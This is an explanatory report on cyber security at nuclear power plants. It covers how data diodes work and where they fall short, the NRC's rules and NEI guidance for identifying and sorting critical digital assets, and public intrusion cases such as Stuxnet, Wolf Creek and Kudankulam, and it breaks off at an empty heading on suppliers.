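An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands, one for each direction. Each end has a transmitter, a small laser or light-emitting diode that turns electrical signals into pulses of light, and a receiver, which turns light back into electrical signals. A data diode has one strand, with only a transmitter on the inner side and only a receiver on the outer side.

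An intruder who takes complete control of the computer on the outer side still cannot send data inward through the diode, because that computer's receiver cannot produce a signal and the inner side has nothing that could detect one. Changing this would require someone to physically alter the hardware at the cabinet. Glass fibre also does not conduct electricity, so an electrical surge on the outer network cannot travel inward along it.

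Nuclear plants install their diodes so that data can leave the protected network but not enter it, because they mainly want to block outside commands. Organisations that want to protect secrets can install the same device the other way round, so that information can enter a confidential network but not leave.

### Why ordinary protocols fail across a diode

Most network software depends on replies. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which underlies email and most database queries, opens a connection in three steps. The sender makes a request, the receiver acknowledges it, and the sender confirms the acknowledgement. The sender then transmits data and resends anything the receiver does not acknowledge.

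When the inner computer tries to open a connection across a diode, its request reaches the outer computer, but the diode blocks the acknowledgement. The inner computer repeats the request several times, then stops without sending any readings.

The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) is simpler because it lets a computer send packets without opening a connection or waiting for replies. However, a computer on an Ethernet network normally requests the destination's hardware address before it sends anything. No answer can return across the diode, so an engineer has to enter the address by hand. Many standard fibre ports also will not transmit until they detect incoming light, so the sending side needs a special port or its own dummy light source.

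Plants that want to use their normal software can run a proxy, a program that acts on behalf of other computers, on each side of the diode. The process works like this:

1. The inner proxy connects to the plant's data-collection system and requests readings. This exchange is two-way, but it stays on the inner side.
2. The inner proxy puts the readings into numbered packets, adds a checksum (a short value for detecting damage) to each one, and sends them through the diode.
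3. The outer proxy checks the packets, puts them in order and records any missing numbers.
4. The outer proxy writes the readings to a copy of the plant's database, and engineers query the copy from their desks.

The engineers' queries reach only the copy, so an intruder who takes over the outer proxy could erase or falsify what the engineers see but could not alter the original records or the equipment that produces them. False readings might still lead someone to make a bad decision, so operators have good reason to rely on displays fed from the inner side.

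The outer proxy can tell from the packet numbers that a packet is missing, but it cannot request another copy. It also cannot signal the inner proxy to slow down when data arrives faster than it can process. The inner proxy has to compensate in advance, most simply by sending every packet more than once.

### A worked example of packet loss

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the inner proxy sends 5,000 readings a second at 16 bytes each, enough for a sensor number, a time and a value. That comes to 80,000 bytes a second, or 0.64 Mbit/s, not counting the addresses and other overhead in each packet. A standard gigabit link can carry more than 1,000 times as much.

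The proxy sends 80 packets a second, or 6,912,000 a day, with 1,000 bytes of readings in each. If one packet in 10,000 is lost, the outer side misses about 690 a day.

If the proxy sends every packet twice, the outer side loses data only when both copies are lost. With a loss rate of one in 10,000, and assuming that losses are independent, this happens to one packet in 100 million, or about one every 14 days. The traffic doubles to 1.28 Mbit/s, which is still trivial. On the same assumption, a third copy would reduce the losses to one packet in roughly 400 years.

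The earlier estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the two copies are lost independently, which is optimistic. A short fibre rarely corrupts data, so packets are probably lost when an outer computer falls behind and discards them until it catches up. If the two copies arrive close together, one stall can discard both. If that happens in only one loss out of 100, the outer side loses about seven packets a day, which is 100 times the earlier estimate. Sending the second copy several seconds after the first would help, provided that stalls are shorter than the delay.

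Engineers can also add one check packet to every group of ten, which lets the outer proxy rebuild any single missing packet. This adds 10% to the traffic, compared with 100% for a second copy. The method fails when two of the 11 packets are lost, which would happen about once every two or three days if losses were independent and occurred at the same rate.

A lost packet contains about 62 readings. If each sensor reports once a second, engineers miss one second of data from 62 sensors, which hardly matters for tracking a slow rise in a bearing's temperature. Losing the record of a one-time event matters more, so the inner proxy could also resend the whole day's event log every night. A broken link is more serious still, because the inner side cannot detect that its packets have stopped arriving. The outer proxy has to raise the alarm, which it can do within seconds because it normally receives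 80 packets a second.

The protection system does not depend on the outer copy, so none of these losses would stop it from shutting down the reactor.

### What the hardware guarantees and what it leaves open

A correctly installed diode prevents any electronic command from traveling inward over that link, even if an attacker knows the plant's passwords, controls every computer on the outer side and has found flaws in both proxies.

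A data diode's guarantee applies only to the link it is installed on. The industry body NEI claims in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that key equipment is "protected from any network-based cyberattacks originating outside the plant". That is fair where diodes or air gaps cover every network route from outside, but it would not hold for a plant with a forgotten modem. At Davis-Besse, a diode in the firewall's position would not have stopped the worm, which came in over the consultant's line.

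Licensees therefore have to look for other links. Under the NRC's guidance, they trace each connection from a critical digital asset to its end. Where they cannot follow a cable by eye, they can test it electronically, for example with a voltmeter. NEI's template requires them to record any undocumented connection and correct it. Somebody can still add a cable after a check. Wired connections are only one of the five ways to reach an asset in NEI's 2018 addendum to its template. The others are wireless links, portable media, the supply chain and physical access.

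A diode also depends on people to install and maintain it correctly. A technician could install it backwards, run a temporary cable around it during a repair and forget to remove it, or replace a failed unit with an ordinary network link. Inspectors can check for all of these mistakes by looking at the cabinet, which is much easier than judging whether several hundred firewall rules are sound.

A diode does not keep outgoing data secret. Anyone who breaks into the outer network can read the copied database and learn how the plant is running, which could help in planning an attack. Malicious software that got inside by another route could send information out through the diode, although it could not receive instructions back over the same link. Encryption can protect the readings while they cross, but staff have to load the keys beforehand because the two sides cannot negotiate a key over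 a one-way link. The cyber rule also covers confidentiality, so a plant needs other measures to protect it.

Software updates are the most persistent difficulty. A vendor cannot send an update through an outward-facing diode or log in remotely to fix a fault, so somebody has to carry the new software in. In the 2022 draft, the NRC staff accepted this if the licensee used several different measures to make sure that the update contained no known malware and that nobody had altered it on the way. A scan for known malware would miss a new malicious program. The staff also wrote that a diode alone would not meet the rule's requirement for defence in depth.

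## Deciding which digital assets are critical

A data diode protects only the devices behind it, so a licensee must first decide which devices to put there. The cyber rule leaves that decision to the licensee, and the NRC has never issued a master list. Licensees' lists were far longer than expected, and in 2014 the industry asked the NRC to narrow the rule.

### From plant systems to a list of assets

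The NRC's 2010 guide and NEI's template take a licensee through much the same steps:

1. **Assemble a team.** Its members need to know computers and networks, plant operations and engineering, physical security, and emergency preparedness. A mixed team should prevent the kind of communication failure that occurred at Davis-Besse.
2. **List the plant's systems.** The team works from drawings and equipment records. It includes systems that are mostly analogue, because somebody may have added a digital part.
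3. **Test each system against the rule's functions.** Systems that perform, support or could harm one of these functions are critical, and so is any system that gives an attacker a path to them.
4. **Find the digital devices.** The team looks in and around each critical system, including inside cabinets, since old drawings may not show a replacement part that contains a processor.
5. **Record pathways and dependencies.** For each device, the team writes down what it does, what it connects to, what it relies on, and what would happen if an attacker controlled it. Devices whose compromise could harm one of the functions become critical digital assets.
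6. **Assign controls.** The team goes through the security controls in the plant's cyber security plan. It applies each one, substitutes something that protects at least as well, or records why the control is irrelevant to that device.

Safety-related systems are fairly easy to recognise, because plants already keep lists of them. Equipment that is only "important to safety" is harder. In July 2012 NEI published a guide to identification, NEI 10-04, with six screening questions for this group, which the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017) reproduces. Put more simply, they ask whether the system:

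- could harm a safety function by failing
- is part of the main way the plant limits a disturbance that threatens one of the barriers around the fuel
- has proved significant to public health and safety, in operating experience or in a probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how likely different accidents are)
- gives operators live, or nearly live, information about the plant during disturbances and accidents
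- belongs to the balance of plant and could affect reactivity and cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance
- helps the plant meet its requirements for defence in depth and diversity

A yes to any question makes the system critical.

The NRC accepted NEI 10-04 in 2012 with two exceptions, which it recounted in its 2022 draft. NEI had wrongly left out some security computers, and its wording on support equipment could have led a licensee to leave out digital test and maintenance equipment. A test set may be in storage most of the time, but technicians connect it directly to safety systems, so an infected one could do more harm than a computer permanently connected to something unimportant.

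### How many assets the plants found

When the industry wrote its template for cyber security plans, it expected each plant to have "small handfuls" of assets that needed an assessment. By 2017, according to NEI, plants had identified "many hundreds if not thousands". These included plants with no digital safety-related systems, so most of the assets cannot have been computers that trip the reactor.

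Many of the devices that plants listed as critical digital assets were small. Commenters on the 2014 petition to the NRC cited cameras, transmitters, digital indicators and wireless crane controls. One said that NRC inspectors treated backup valve position indicators as critical digital assets, which added hundreds of components to the list. An operator might look at such an indicator during an abnormal event, but the commenter argued that a false reading would at worst delay the response.

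The number of critical assets matters because each one adds paperwork. Suppose a plant has 1,000 assets and its plan contains 100 controls. The team then has to record 100,000 answers, one for each control on each asset. At ten minutes each, that would take one person working full time more than eight years, or about 16,700 hours, before any new protection is installed. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the industry cared so much about the length of the list.

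In August 2021, the NRC acknowledged that the number of critical digital assets "far exceeded" its estimates and that its 2009 analysis had underestimated the cost of the rule, though it did not say by how many dollars. The agency attributed the long lists to many licensees taking a "conservative approach", meaning that they included a device when in doubt. That is probably true, but the licensees had good reason to be cautious, because leaving out an important device could violate the rule, while listing a harmless indicator only wasted money.

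### How the balance of plant came under the NRC

Turbine and feedwater controls were added to the lists of critical digital assets because of a dispute over which agency should regulate them. In Order No. 706, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved cyber standards for the grid written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose reliability standards FERC can enforce. The order exempted "facilities regulated by the NRC".

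The NRC's staff read 10 CFR 73.54 as covering digital systems whose compromise could lead, directly or indirectly, to radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that endangers the public through radiation. Some equipment at a nuclear plant could be very important to the grid without meeting that description, and neither the NRC's rule nor NERC's standards would have covered it. In 2009 FERC therefore issued Order No. 706-B, which applied NERC's standards to any balance-of-plant equipment that the NRC's rule did not cover.

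Plants then faced two cyber regulators, and the boundary between their jurisdictions lay somewhere in the turbine building. On 21 October 2010, the NRC's commissioners settled the matter by deciding, as a matter of policy, that the cyber rule should be interpreted to include balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". A month later, the staff defined this as equipment that could directly or indirectly affect reactivity if compromised. A turbine qualifies because a turbine trip can cause the reactor to trip.

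The text of the rule did not change, but licensees amended their cyber security plans, which now cover electrical distribution equipment up to the first connection with the offsite system. *Endorsement of NEI White Paper* (Gross, 2020), an NEI submission to the NRC, describes the 2010 decision as an expansion of the rule and places FERC's order after it, although the order came first. The NRC denies expanding the rule, since it had always meant the rule to cover indirect causes of sabotage.

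"Affect reactivity" was a vague test. According to Gross, some licensees took it to mean a disturbance that changed the reactor's thermal power by more than 20%, while others took it to mean any uncontrolled change in power. A plant using the second reading would list more critical digital assets than an identical plant using the first.

### Sorting assets by consequence

NEI's answer to the long lists was a second guide, NEI 13-10, which sorts assets that are already on the list. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 13-10* (2014), the first edition, had two categories, direct and indirect. By February 2017 there were four:

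| Category | What the licensee must show | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency preparedness | The asset supports only emergency preparedness, and trained staff have an independent way to do the same job | Four of the seven baseline controls |
| Balance of plant | The asset is critical only because of the reactivity question | All seven baseline controls, plus six more if its compromise could trip the reactor |
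| Indirect | Staff would detect a compromise and compensate for it before it harmed a safety-related or security function | All seven baseline controls |
| Direct | Nothing, because this is the default | The full set in the plant's plan |

Direct assets include the digital governor that controls the speed of an emergency diesel generator, pressure instruments that feed the reactor protection system, and the servers that support the guards' alarms. Licensees can assess similar devices as a group. If a plant establishes that a model of pressure transmitter belongs to a particular class, other plants can use that finding after checking that their own units match.

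The seven baseline controls for the lighter categories are:

- a location inside the protected or vital area, or equivalent physical protection
- no wireless networking on the asset or anything connected to it
- an air gap or a deterministic device, such as a data diode, between the asset and outside networks
- restrictions on portable media and mobile devices
- a review of every change before staff make it
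- regular checks that the equipment still works
- continuing checks that the other controls are still in place

Emergency preparedness assets need only the last four because they have to communicate with people offsite. For the same reason, NEI exempted some communication systems and log-collecting servers in other categories from the isolation requirement, provided they do not give an attacker a path to isolated equipment.

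Balance-of-plant assets that could trip the reactor have six extra controls, which cover account management, failed login attempts, authentication policy, passwords, software updates and limits on each user's privileges. NEI added them to match NERC's standards. A plant applies each control only where the device supports it. An older controller, for example, may have no user accounts to manage.

A licensee may not use redundancy to move an asset into a lighter category. Each of the four pressure channels in a protection system is therefore classified as direct. This is sensible because digital channels may share the same software.

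Plants can use lighter controls without amending their plans because the plans already allow alternative controls that protect at least as well as the originals. NEI argues that a low-consequence asset with the baseline controls meets this standard. This claim is easier to accept for the plant as a whole than for the individual device, because a device with fewer controls is easier to compromise. The argument works only if the licensee is right that compromising the device would have little consequence.

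NEI gave three reasons why a compromise of the balance of plant could not harm the safety systems: existing accident analyses cover the failure of the equipment, operators can keep the plant within its safety limits by manual action, and the safety equipment is isolated from the balance of plant. The third reason is the strongest where the isolation is physical. The first is weaker against a deliberate attacker, because accident analyses generally start from one event and assume a limited number of further failures, whereas an attacker on a shared control network could disrupt several systems at once and choose when to do it.

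### A feedwater controller and a workshop screen

A hypothetical pressurized water reactor has a digital controller for its main feedwater pumps and a screen in a maintenance workshop that shows the temperature of the pumps' bearings.

The controller is not safety-related, because a separate auxiliary system feeds the steam generators in an emergency. The team answers yes only to the reactivity question among NEI's six, so the controller is a balance-of-plant asset. Since tampering with it could trip the reactor, the plant must apply the seven baseline controls and, where possible, the six extra ones.

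This result depends on how the controller is connected. If it shared a network with the governor of an auxiliary feedwater pump, an intruder might use it to attack both the normal and the emergency water supply. Such an attack could harm a safety function, so the licensee would have to separate the two devices or treat the controller as direct.

The workshop screen's place on the list depends on its connections and on how people use it:

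- **It reads a copy of the data outside the diode.** It can send nothing to the pumps, and nobody relies on it for safety, security or emergency work. The team leaves it off the list and records the reason.
- **Its cable runs to the controller's own network.** Somebody who plugged an infected memory stick into the screen could now send messages to the controller. The screen becomes an asset because it is a path, and the sensible response is probably to remove the cable.
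- **It also shows the temperature in the emergency diesel room.** If staff use the reading to notice a ventilation failure, the screen supports a safety system. It can still be indirect if they have another way of checking, such as a thermometer on the wall.

In the last case the licensee has to show that staff would discover a false reading in time. Suppose the ventilation could fail unnoticed, the diesel's electronics would overheat ten hours later, and setting up portable fans takes one hour. If workers read the wall thermometer every 12 hours, they might not discover the failure until hour 12, which is too late. If they read it every six hours, the fans would be running by hour seven at the latest. The screen would therefore qualify as indirect with the six-hour check but not with the 12-hour one, even though its software is the same in both cases.

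### The petition to narrow the rule

Sorting assets made each one cheaper to protect but did not shorten the list. In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, dated 12 June 2014, Pietrangelo (2014), NEI's chief nuclear officer, asked the NRC to limit the rule to equipment necessary to prevent serious damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel (used fuel that is still highly radioactive), plus equipment whose failure would trip the reactor. The imaginary feedwater controller would have stayed in scope, but most emergency communications would have dropped out.

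NEI's main argument was that a plant's cyber programme should go no further than its physical security programme, which exists to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. Guards protect "target sets", the combinations of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause either. NEI argued that most of the hundreds or thousands of listed devices had no direct connection with radiological sabotage, and gave fax machines, pagers, radios, hand-held calibration devices and some calculators as examples. It said that work on these devices was diverting attention from the ones that did matter.

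NEI also objected to how the NRC adopted the rule. The 2006 proposal did not contain the final rule's list of covered functions, so the public could not comment on the list, and its effects were probably unclear in 2009.

The NRC received 19 comments, of which 15 supported the petition and two opposed it. Supporters wrote that minor devices competed for money with modifications that would make plants safer. Some said the rule should not cover the plant process computer. The opponents wrote that attacks on equipment outside NEI's narrower scope could still contribute to a core melt, and that a plant with compromised communications might be unable to notify emergency responders.

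The NRC took seven years to decide and published its denial on 10 August 2021. It agreed with NEI that the programme must protect against core damage and spent fuel sabotage, but it did not accept that this meant protecting only the devices that could cause them directly, because an attacker might use a minor device to reach an important one. It also held that emergency systems belonged in the rule because they limit the harm to the public if sabotage succeeds. The agency rejected the comparison with target sets as well. Licensees must consider cyber attacks as a threat to the equipment when they draw up those sets, but this does not set the limits of the cyber programme.

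The NRC answered the procedural complaint by pointing out that the 2006 proposal already covered computers whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. The final list spelled this out in response to a comment that the wording was unclear. The NRC has the better case, since a reader could hardly have concluded that the proposal left out emergency systems.

About the fax machines, the NRC replied that the rule had never required plants to protect every device associated with a covered function. A device needs protection only if its compromise could harm the function, and the licensee decides this by analysing its own site. The agency called the long lists "an implementation issue" and gave the same answer about the plant process computer.

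The early incidents mostly support the NRC on scope. The Slammer worm entered through a server with no safety function and disabled the plant process computer, a system some commenters wanted to exempt. NEI had the stronger case on cost, because the NRC conceded that it had underestimated both the number of assets and the expense. But the high cost was also a reason to improve screening, which did not require amending the rule.

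### What changed in the guidance

By the time of the denial, the NRC and NEI had been revising the guidance for several years. Andersen (2017), head of the NRC's division for physical and cyber security policy, asked NEI to correct NEI 13-10, including its use of the word "safety". NEI issued Revision 6 that August, and the NRC accepted it in September. In 2019 the NRC's cyber security staff reviewed the whole programme and concluded that the guidance on identifying assets needed further work. NEI then submitted white papers on safety, security, emergency preparedness and balance-of-plant assets.

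The balance-of-plant paper shows what the industry wanted. In it, Gross proposed to replace the disputed "affect reactivity" test with a measurable one. An asset would count only if its compromise caused an unplanned shutdown or disturbance that reduced the unit's electrical output to zero within 15 minutes. NEI took the time limit from NERC's standards. It also proposed three classes of plant:

| Class | Main criterion | Proposed treatment of isolated balance-of-plant assets inside the protected area |
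| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Loss of more than 3,000 MW to the grid | The seven baseline controls |
| Medium | Loss of more than 1,500 MW, or a special role in keeping the grid stable | The seven baseline controls |
| Low | Everything else | Site-wide programmes, such as training, physical security, isolation and control of portable media |

NEI expected most plants to be in the low class and wanted to delete the six extra controls for assets that could trip the reactor. The imaginary feedwater controller, at a single 1,100 MW unit with no special role on the grid, would remain a critical digital asset because losing feedwater would stop the generator within minutes, but it would no longer need its own password and account controls.

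The new test is clearer, but it measures the effect on the grid instead of the effect on the reactor. A controller that an attacker could use to cut reactor power from 100% to 70% and hold it there was a balance-of-plant asset under either of the licensees' earlier readings. It would not be one under the 15-minute test, because the unit would still be generating. NEI maintained that the change would not affect nuclear safety, and the other five screening questions would still identify a controller whose failure could harm a safety function. And the balance of plant came under the NRC largely because of the grid. Still, a licensee that answered the other five questions carelessly would lose the protection that the reactivity test used to provide.

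The NRC let licensees use the balance-of-plant paper but said its letter was "not an endorsement" and that it expected to see the changes in a future revision of the guides. Plants that adopted the paper had to make sure their cyber security plans remained as effective as before and keep the assessments for inspectors.

NEI revised both guides in October 2021, and the NRC accepted the revisions on 20 May 2022. Sampson (2022) wrote in *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 7* that licensees could use all of the sorting guide. In a companion letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of NEI 10-04*, she wrote the same about the third revision of the identification guide, which resolved the old problem with security systems. The NRC had already addressed test equipment in a 2017 clarification.

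The identification guide now lets licensees consider alternatives earlier. Under the 2017 method, a plant with satellite phones as a backup still had to list its telephone exchange as a critical digital asset, though it could apply fewer controls. Under the newer method, the satellite phones can keep the exchange off the list. Licensees can make a similar case for equipment that supports security systems if they have another way to perform its function. In its letter, the NRC warned licensees not to extend reasoning written for one kind of asset to another, so a plant cannot use the satellite phone argument to drop a pressure channel.

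In February 2023 the NRC revised its Regulatory Guide 5.71 to refer to the industry's guidance. NEI had thus got much of the relief it wanted, though the rule still covers emergency and security functions. The NRC had predicted shorter lists of critical digital assets and lower costs, without giving figures. It later adopted a consequence-based approach for new reactors too, but for operating reactors that approach exists only in guidance and plans.

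Shorter lists also carry a risk. Because the workshop screen is not on the list, a technician could later move its cable to the feedwater controller's network without anyone having to review the change to the screen. Staff would catch the problem only if the technician recognised that plugging something into that network also modified the controller.

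## Intrusions since 2010 and routes around a network barrier

Five cases since 2010 give some idea of how well isolation protects nuclear facilities. In three of them, intruders got into office networks or staff email, and officials reported no effect on control systems. In the other two, malware reached equipment with no internet connection. Only one of the five cases, Wolf Creek in Kansas, involved a plant that the NRC regulates.

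| Facility and date | What the intruders or malware reached | What officials reported as unaffected | Who confirmed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natanz uranium enrichment plant, Iran (found in 2010) | Controls of the centrifuges | Most of the centrifuges | Iran's president, in part |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea (December 2014) | Staff email and online communities, possibly the company's internal network | Reactor controls | The company and South Korean prosecutors |
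| Gundremmingen B, Germany (April 2016) | A computer connected with fuel handling, and 18 removable drives | Systems that control the nuclear process | The operator, RWE |
| Wolf Creek, United States (May 2017) | Part of the business network | Industrial control systems | The US Justice Department and the plant's owner |
| Kudankulam, India (September 2019) | A computer on the administrative network | Control and instrumentation systems | The operator and a government minister |

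### Intrusions into offices and email

Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power ran all of South Korea's nuclear plants, whose 23 reactors supplied about 35% of the country's electricity. In December 2014 hackers leaked reactor blueprints, manuals and the personal information of 10,000 employees. According to 38 North's *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024), the attack did not directly affect the plants' control systems.

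Accounts differ on whether the hackers got into the company's internal network. Control Engineering's *Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power highlights the vulnerability of critical systems* describes an email with a malicious attachment that went to thousands of current and former employees and gave the hackers a foothold in the network. HeraldK's *N. Korea behind nuke power plant data leakage* (2015) reports that South Korean prosecutors concluded the hackers took 94 items from email accounts and online communities that staff used, without directly entering the company's network. The prosecutors' account is probably more reliable because they had access to the evidence, but their findings were interim, and a hacker had released more files less than a week earlier.

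Park and Cho report in *South Korea Blames North Korea for December Hack on Nuclear Operator* that prosecutors blamed North Korea, citing internet addresses and similarities in the malicious code, and that North Korea denied it. The prosecutors also said the stolen material was mostly training documents and "far from critical". A data diode at the plants would not have protected documents that employees already had in their email.

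Wolf Creek is the best evidence that isolation works, because US prosecutors allege that the intruders were after industrial controls. In May 2017 the intruders sent deceptive emails to selected employees, got into part of the business network and collected staff credentials. The Kansas radio station KVOE reported that, according to the indictment, this part of the network had no connection to the control systems. The plant's owner, Evergy, said the intruders never gained access to the systems that operate the plant.

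The charges took almost five years to become public. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 26 August 2021, and the Justice Department unsealed it on 24 March 2022, according to Rosenberg (2022) in *Inside Story*. The three defendants belonged to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service. The indictment also alleges that they targeted NRC employees, as E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* reported. The NRC holds the cyber security plan of every US plant, so its staff are a sensible target for anyone studying the industry's defences.

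The indictment is an accusation, and it leaves open whether the intruders tried and failed to move from the business network towards the plant or only collected credentials for later. This is hard to tell from the outside, and only an attempt to reach the plant would have tested the barrier.

Fortune (2022) reported that the Justice Department announced a second indictment the same day. It concerned Triton, malware that attacked the safety shutdown controllers of a refinery outside the United States. These controllers are the refinery's equivalent of a reactor protection system. No such attack on a nuclear plant is publicly known.

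India's computer emergency response team noticed the malware at Kudankulam, a plant run by the Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL), on 4 September 2019, according to The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant*. The public first heard of it on 28 October, when Pukhraj Singh, a security researcher, wrote on Twitter that intruders had gained "domain controller-level access", meaning control of a server that manages logins across a network. POWER's *Malware Discovered at Nuclear Plant in India* reports that the plant called this false on 29 October and pointed out that its control systems were isolated. NPCIL confirmed the infection on 30 October.

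The claim concerned office logins and the Kudankulam plant's reply concerned reactor controls, so both could be true. On 4 November the plant went further and announced that its critical systems were "air-gapped and impossible to hack", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019). On 20 November a minister, Jitendra Singh, was more careful. He told parliament that the control and instrumentation system had no connection to the internet, the intranet or the administrative network, as World Nuclear News' *Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms* reports.

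Security researchers identified the malware as a version of Dtrack, which they linked to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit. It is still unclear how the malware arrived, what it copied and whether Pukhraj Singh was right about the logins.

### Malware on isolated equipment

In April 2016 RWE announced that it had found two viruses, W32.Ramnit and Conficker, at unit B of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant. They were in a computer system that RWE had retrofitted in 2008 with software for displaying data, according to the Reuters report *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says*. In ITPro's *German nuclear power plant finds malware on its systems*, RWE described the system as part of the machine that loads fuel assemblies. RWE also found malware on 18 removable drives, mainly USB sticks, used with office computers.

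The security software company Trend Micro reported in *Malware Discovered in German Nuclear Power Plant* that, according to a plant spokesman, the systems controlling the nuclear process were analogue and so out of reach of cyber threats. Jowitt's *German Nuclear Plant Is 'Riddled' With Malware* reported that RWE also informed Germany's federal office for information security.

Nobody has established publicly how the viruses got in. Both can spread on removable drives, so a memory stick is the most likely source. Both were common malware, not written for power plants. A post on a security forum, *Malware attack at German Nuclear power plant*, says the viruses did no harm because the plant was isolated and they needed the internet to contact whoever controlled them. The post is a weak source, but its explanation fits Trend Micro's description of Ramnit, which gives a remote attacker access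 to the infected machine.

Stuxnet carried its attack instructions with it, so it could do damage without contact with its makers. It destroyed centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium, and most reports attribute it to US and Israeli intelligence agencies, according to Control Engineering. In November 2010 Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The usual account is that a USB drive brought Stuxnet into an air-gapped network. No government has disclosed who carried the drive or whether that person knew what was on it.

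The attack showed that a well-resourced attacker could get a program across an air gap and damage the machinery on the other side. It is weak evidence on whether someone could defeat a reactor's safety functions, because an enrichment plant has no chain reaction to stop and no decay heat to remove.

### How much the public cases can prove

At least one nuclear company has had an intrusion since Kudankulam, the latest of the five cases. In February 2021 the Brazilian utility Eletrobras disclosed that ransomware, malware that locks up data until the victim pays, had hit the administrative network of its nuclear subsidiary. Eletrobras said the systems that operate the reactors were separate from that network.

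Officials did not report an intruder in reactor control or shutdown systems in any of the cases at reactor operators. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, partly because the operators and governments involved decide what to disclose and when. Indian authorities knew about the Kudankulam intrusion for eight weeks before NPCIL confirmed it, and NPCIL did so only after Pukhraj Singh tweeted about it. US licensees must notify the NRC of certain cyber attacks, but the agency withholds sensitive security information, including the substance of its 2002 and 2003 orders, so it could have a serious American case in its files without the public knowing.

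Operators can also disclose only what they have found. Conficker first appeared in 2008, the year of the retrofit at Gundremmingen, so it could have been on that computer for years. Those viruses were old and easy to recognise. An intruder who planned to use access to a control network later would try harder to stay hidden.

Suppose, for illustration, that each intrusion into a reactor control network has a 30% chance of becoming public. If three had happened, there would be a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that none had become public. The public record is more complete for accidents than for intrusions, because nobody could hide a melted reactor core for long.

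### Portable media and maintenance computers

A one-way link closes only the network route. Attackers can still use portable media, wireless links, the supply chain or physical access. In its 2022 draft guide, the NRC distinguished technical controls, which hardware or software carries out automatically, from operational controls, which are "typically performed by humans". The operational controls include maintenance, staff vetting, physical protection and the protection of portable media.

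In its template of January 2010, NEI counted carrying files to a device by hand as an indirect connection, so a device that never touches a network can still be a critical digital asset. The main controls in the template are:

- Staff disable USB ports and similar interfaces that the asset does not need.
- They check laptops, memory sticks and test equipment for malicious code before using them on a critical digital asset.
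- A mobile device stays within one security level, unless the plant's programme for test equipment governs the move.
- The plant controls the removal of maintenance equipment, for example by keeping it on site or by checking its integrity before it comes back. If staff cannot verify a device that has been outside, they wipe or destroy it.

Plants commonly do the checking at a scanning station, a separate computer dedicated to the task. An up-to-date scanner should have caught both Gundremmingen viruses, but it would probably have missed Stuxnet before 2010, when nobody had a description of it to compare against. NEI wanted plants to use anti-malware products from several vendors, which helps when one recognises something that another misses. The scanners also need regular updates, and at an isolated station somebody has to bring those in too.

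NEI therefore added controls that do not depend on recognising malware. Where technically feasible, a hardwired switch on the asset prevents changes to its software until someone operates the switch. Staff can also compare the installed software with a trusted copy. If that copy is clean, the comparison reveals unauthorised changes even when the malicious code is new.

Dedicated devices reduce how often anything crosses the boundary. A laptop that stays in a locked cabinet on the inner side and connects only to safety equipment has few chances to pick up an infection. But it can physically connect to other things, so the protection depends on staff using the right laptop every time.

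A scanning station protects only against memory sticks that technicians bring to it. Suppose staff carry a device across the boundary 20 times a week, or 1,040 times a year, and skip the scan once in every 1,000 times. About one unscanned device would then get in each year. Nearly all of these would be clean, but the scanner would not protect the plant from one that was infected. A disabled port blocks the device even if a technician in a hurry skips the scan. Disabling a port is a hardware control if the plant removes or physically blocks it, and a software control if the plant only changes a setting.

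### Wireless links

A radio signal can pass through a wall or over a fence and bypass a data diode, so plants ban wireless links to their most important equipment. *Study of Wireless Technology Implementation in Isolated, High Consequence Networks* (Haddad, Lamb and colleagues, 2022), prepared for the NRC by two national laboratories, reported that the cyber security plans of the operating US fleet prohibit licensees from using wireless technology across security levels isolated by a data diode. The plans also prohibit its use for critical digital assets associated with safety-related or important-to-safety functions.

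10 CFR 73.54 does not mention wireless, so the wireless ban came through the guidance and the approved plans. The NRC's 2010 guide contains the ban, along with instructions to disable unused wireless features and to scan for unauthorised access points at least once a week. NEI's template of January 2010 restricted wireless access and required a justification for it, but did not ban it outright.

Haddad and colleagues explain that the standard security controls in the plans assume that safety and security assets have a small "attack surface" (few points where an attacker could reach them), because diodes block inbound network traffic and the wireless ban removes radio links. A licensee that brought in wireless would have to reconsider all the controls it had relaxed on that assumption. It could still try to substitute an alternative control. It could also change its plan by amending the licence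 or, in some circumstances, under a procedure for changing security plans.

Buying equipment without a radio is getting harder, because many digital replacements for analogue parts come with wireless built in. The UK's nuclear regulator told the researchers that EDF Energy, which is building the Hinkley Point C plant, has struggled to ensure that Wi-Fi is disabled on all its digital devices. Wireless also appeals to the industry because cables are expensive to install in a nuclear plant. One US licensee uses wireless sensors to monitor some of its analogue gauges, but its staff still take manual readings and do not base decisions on the wireless data.

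Haddad and colleagues found no public example of wireless technology in critical functions at other high-risk industrial facilities. Their interviews found only two uses in safety functions, both at the research stage at a British plant. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, *Criteria for Determining the Safety of Wireless Technologies*, gives a second reason for the industry's caution besides the risk of attack: radio signals can interfere with existing plant equipment.

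NEI listed wireless restrictions among its technical controls, but plants have to enforce them. No command can restore the link if the manufacturer leaves out the radio or an engineer removes it, but an update or a mistake could reverse a menu setting that turns the radio off. In both cases, somebody first has to notice that the new part contains a radio. The weekly scan is a backstop, but it depends on staff doing it, and an unauthorised access point could go unnoticed for days.

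### Suppliers and their software

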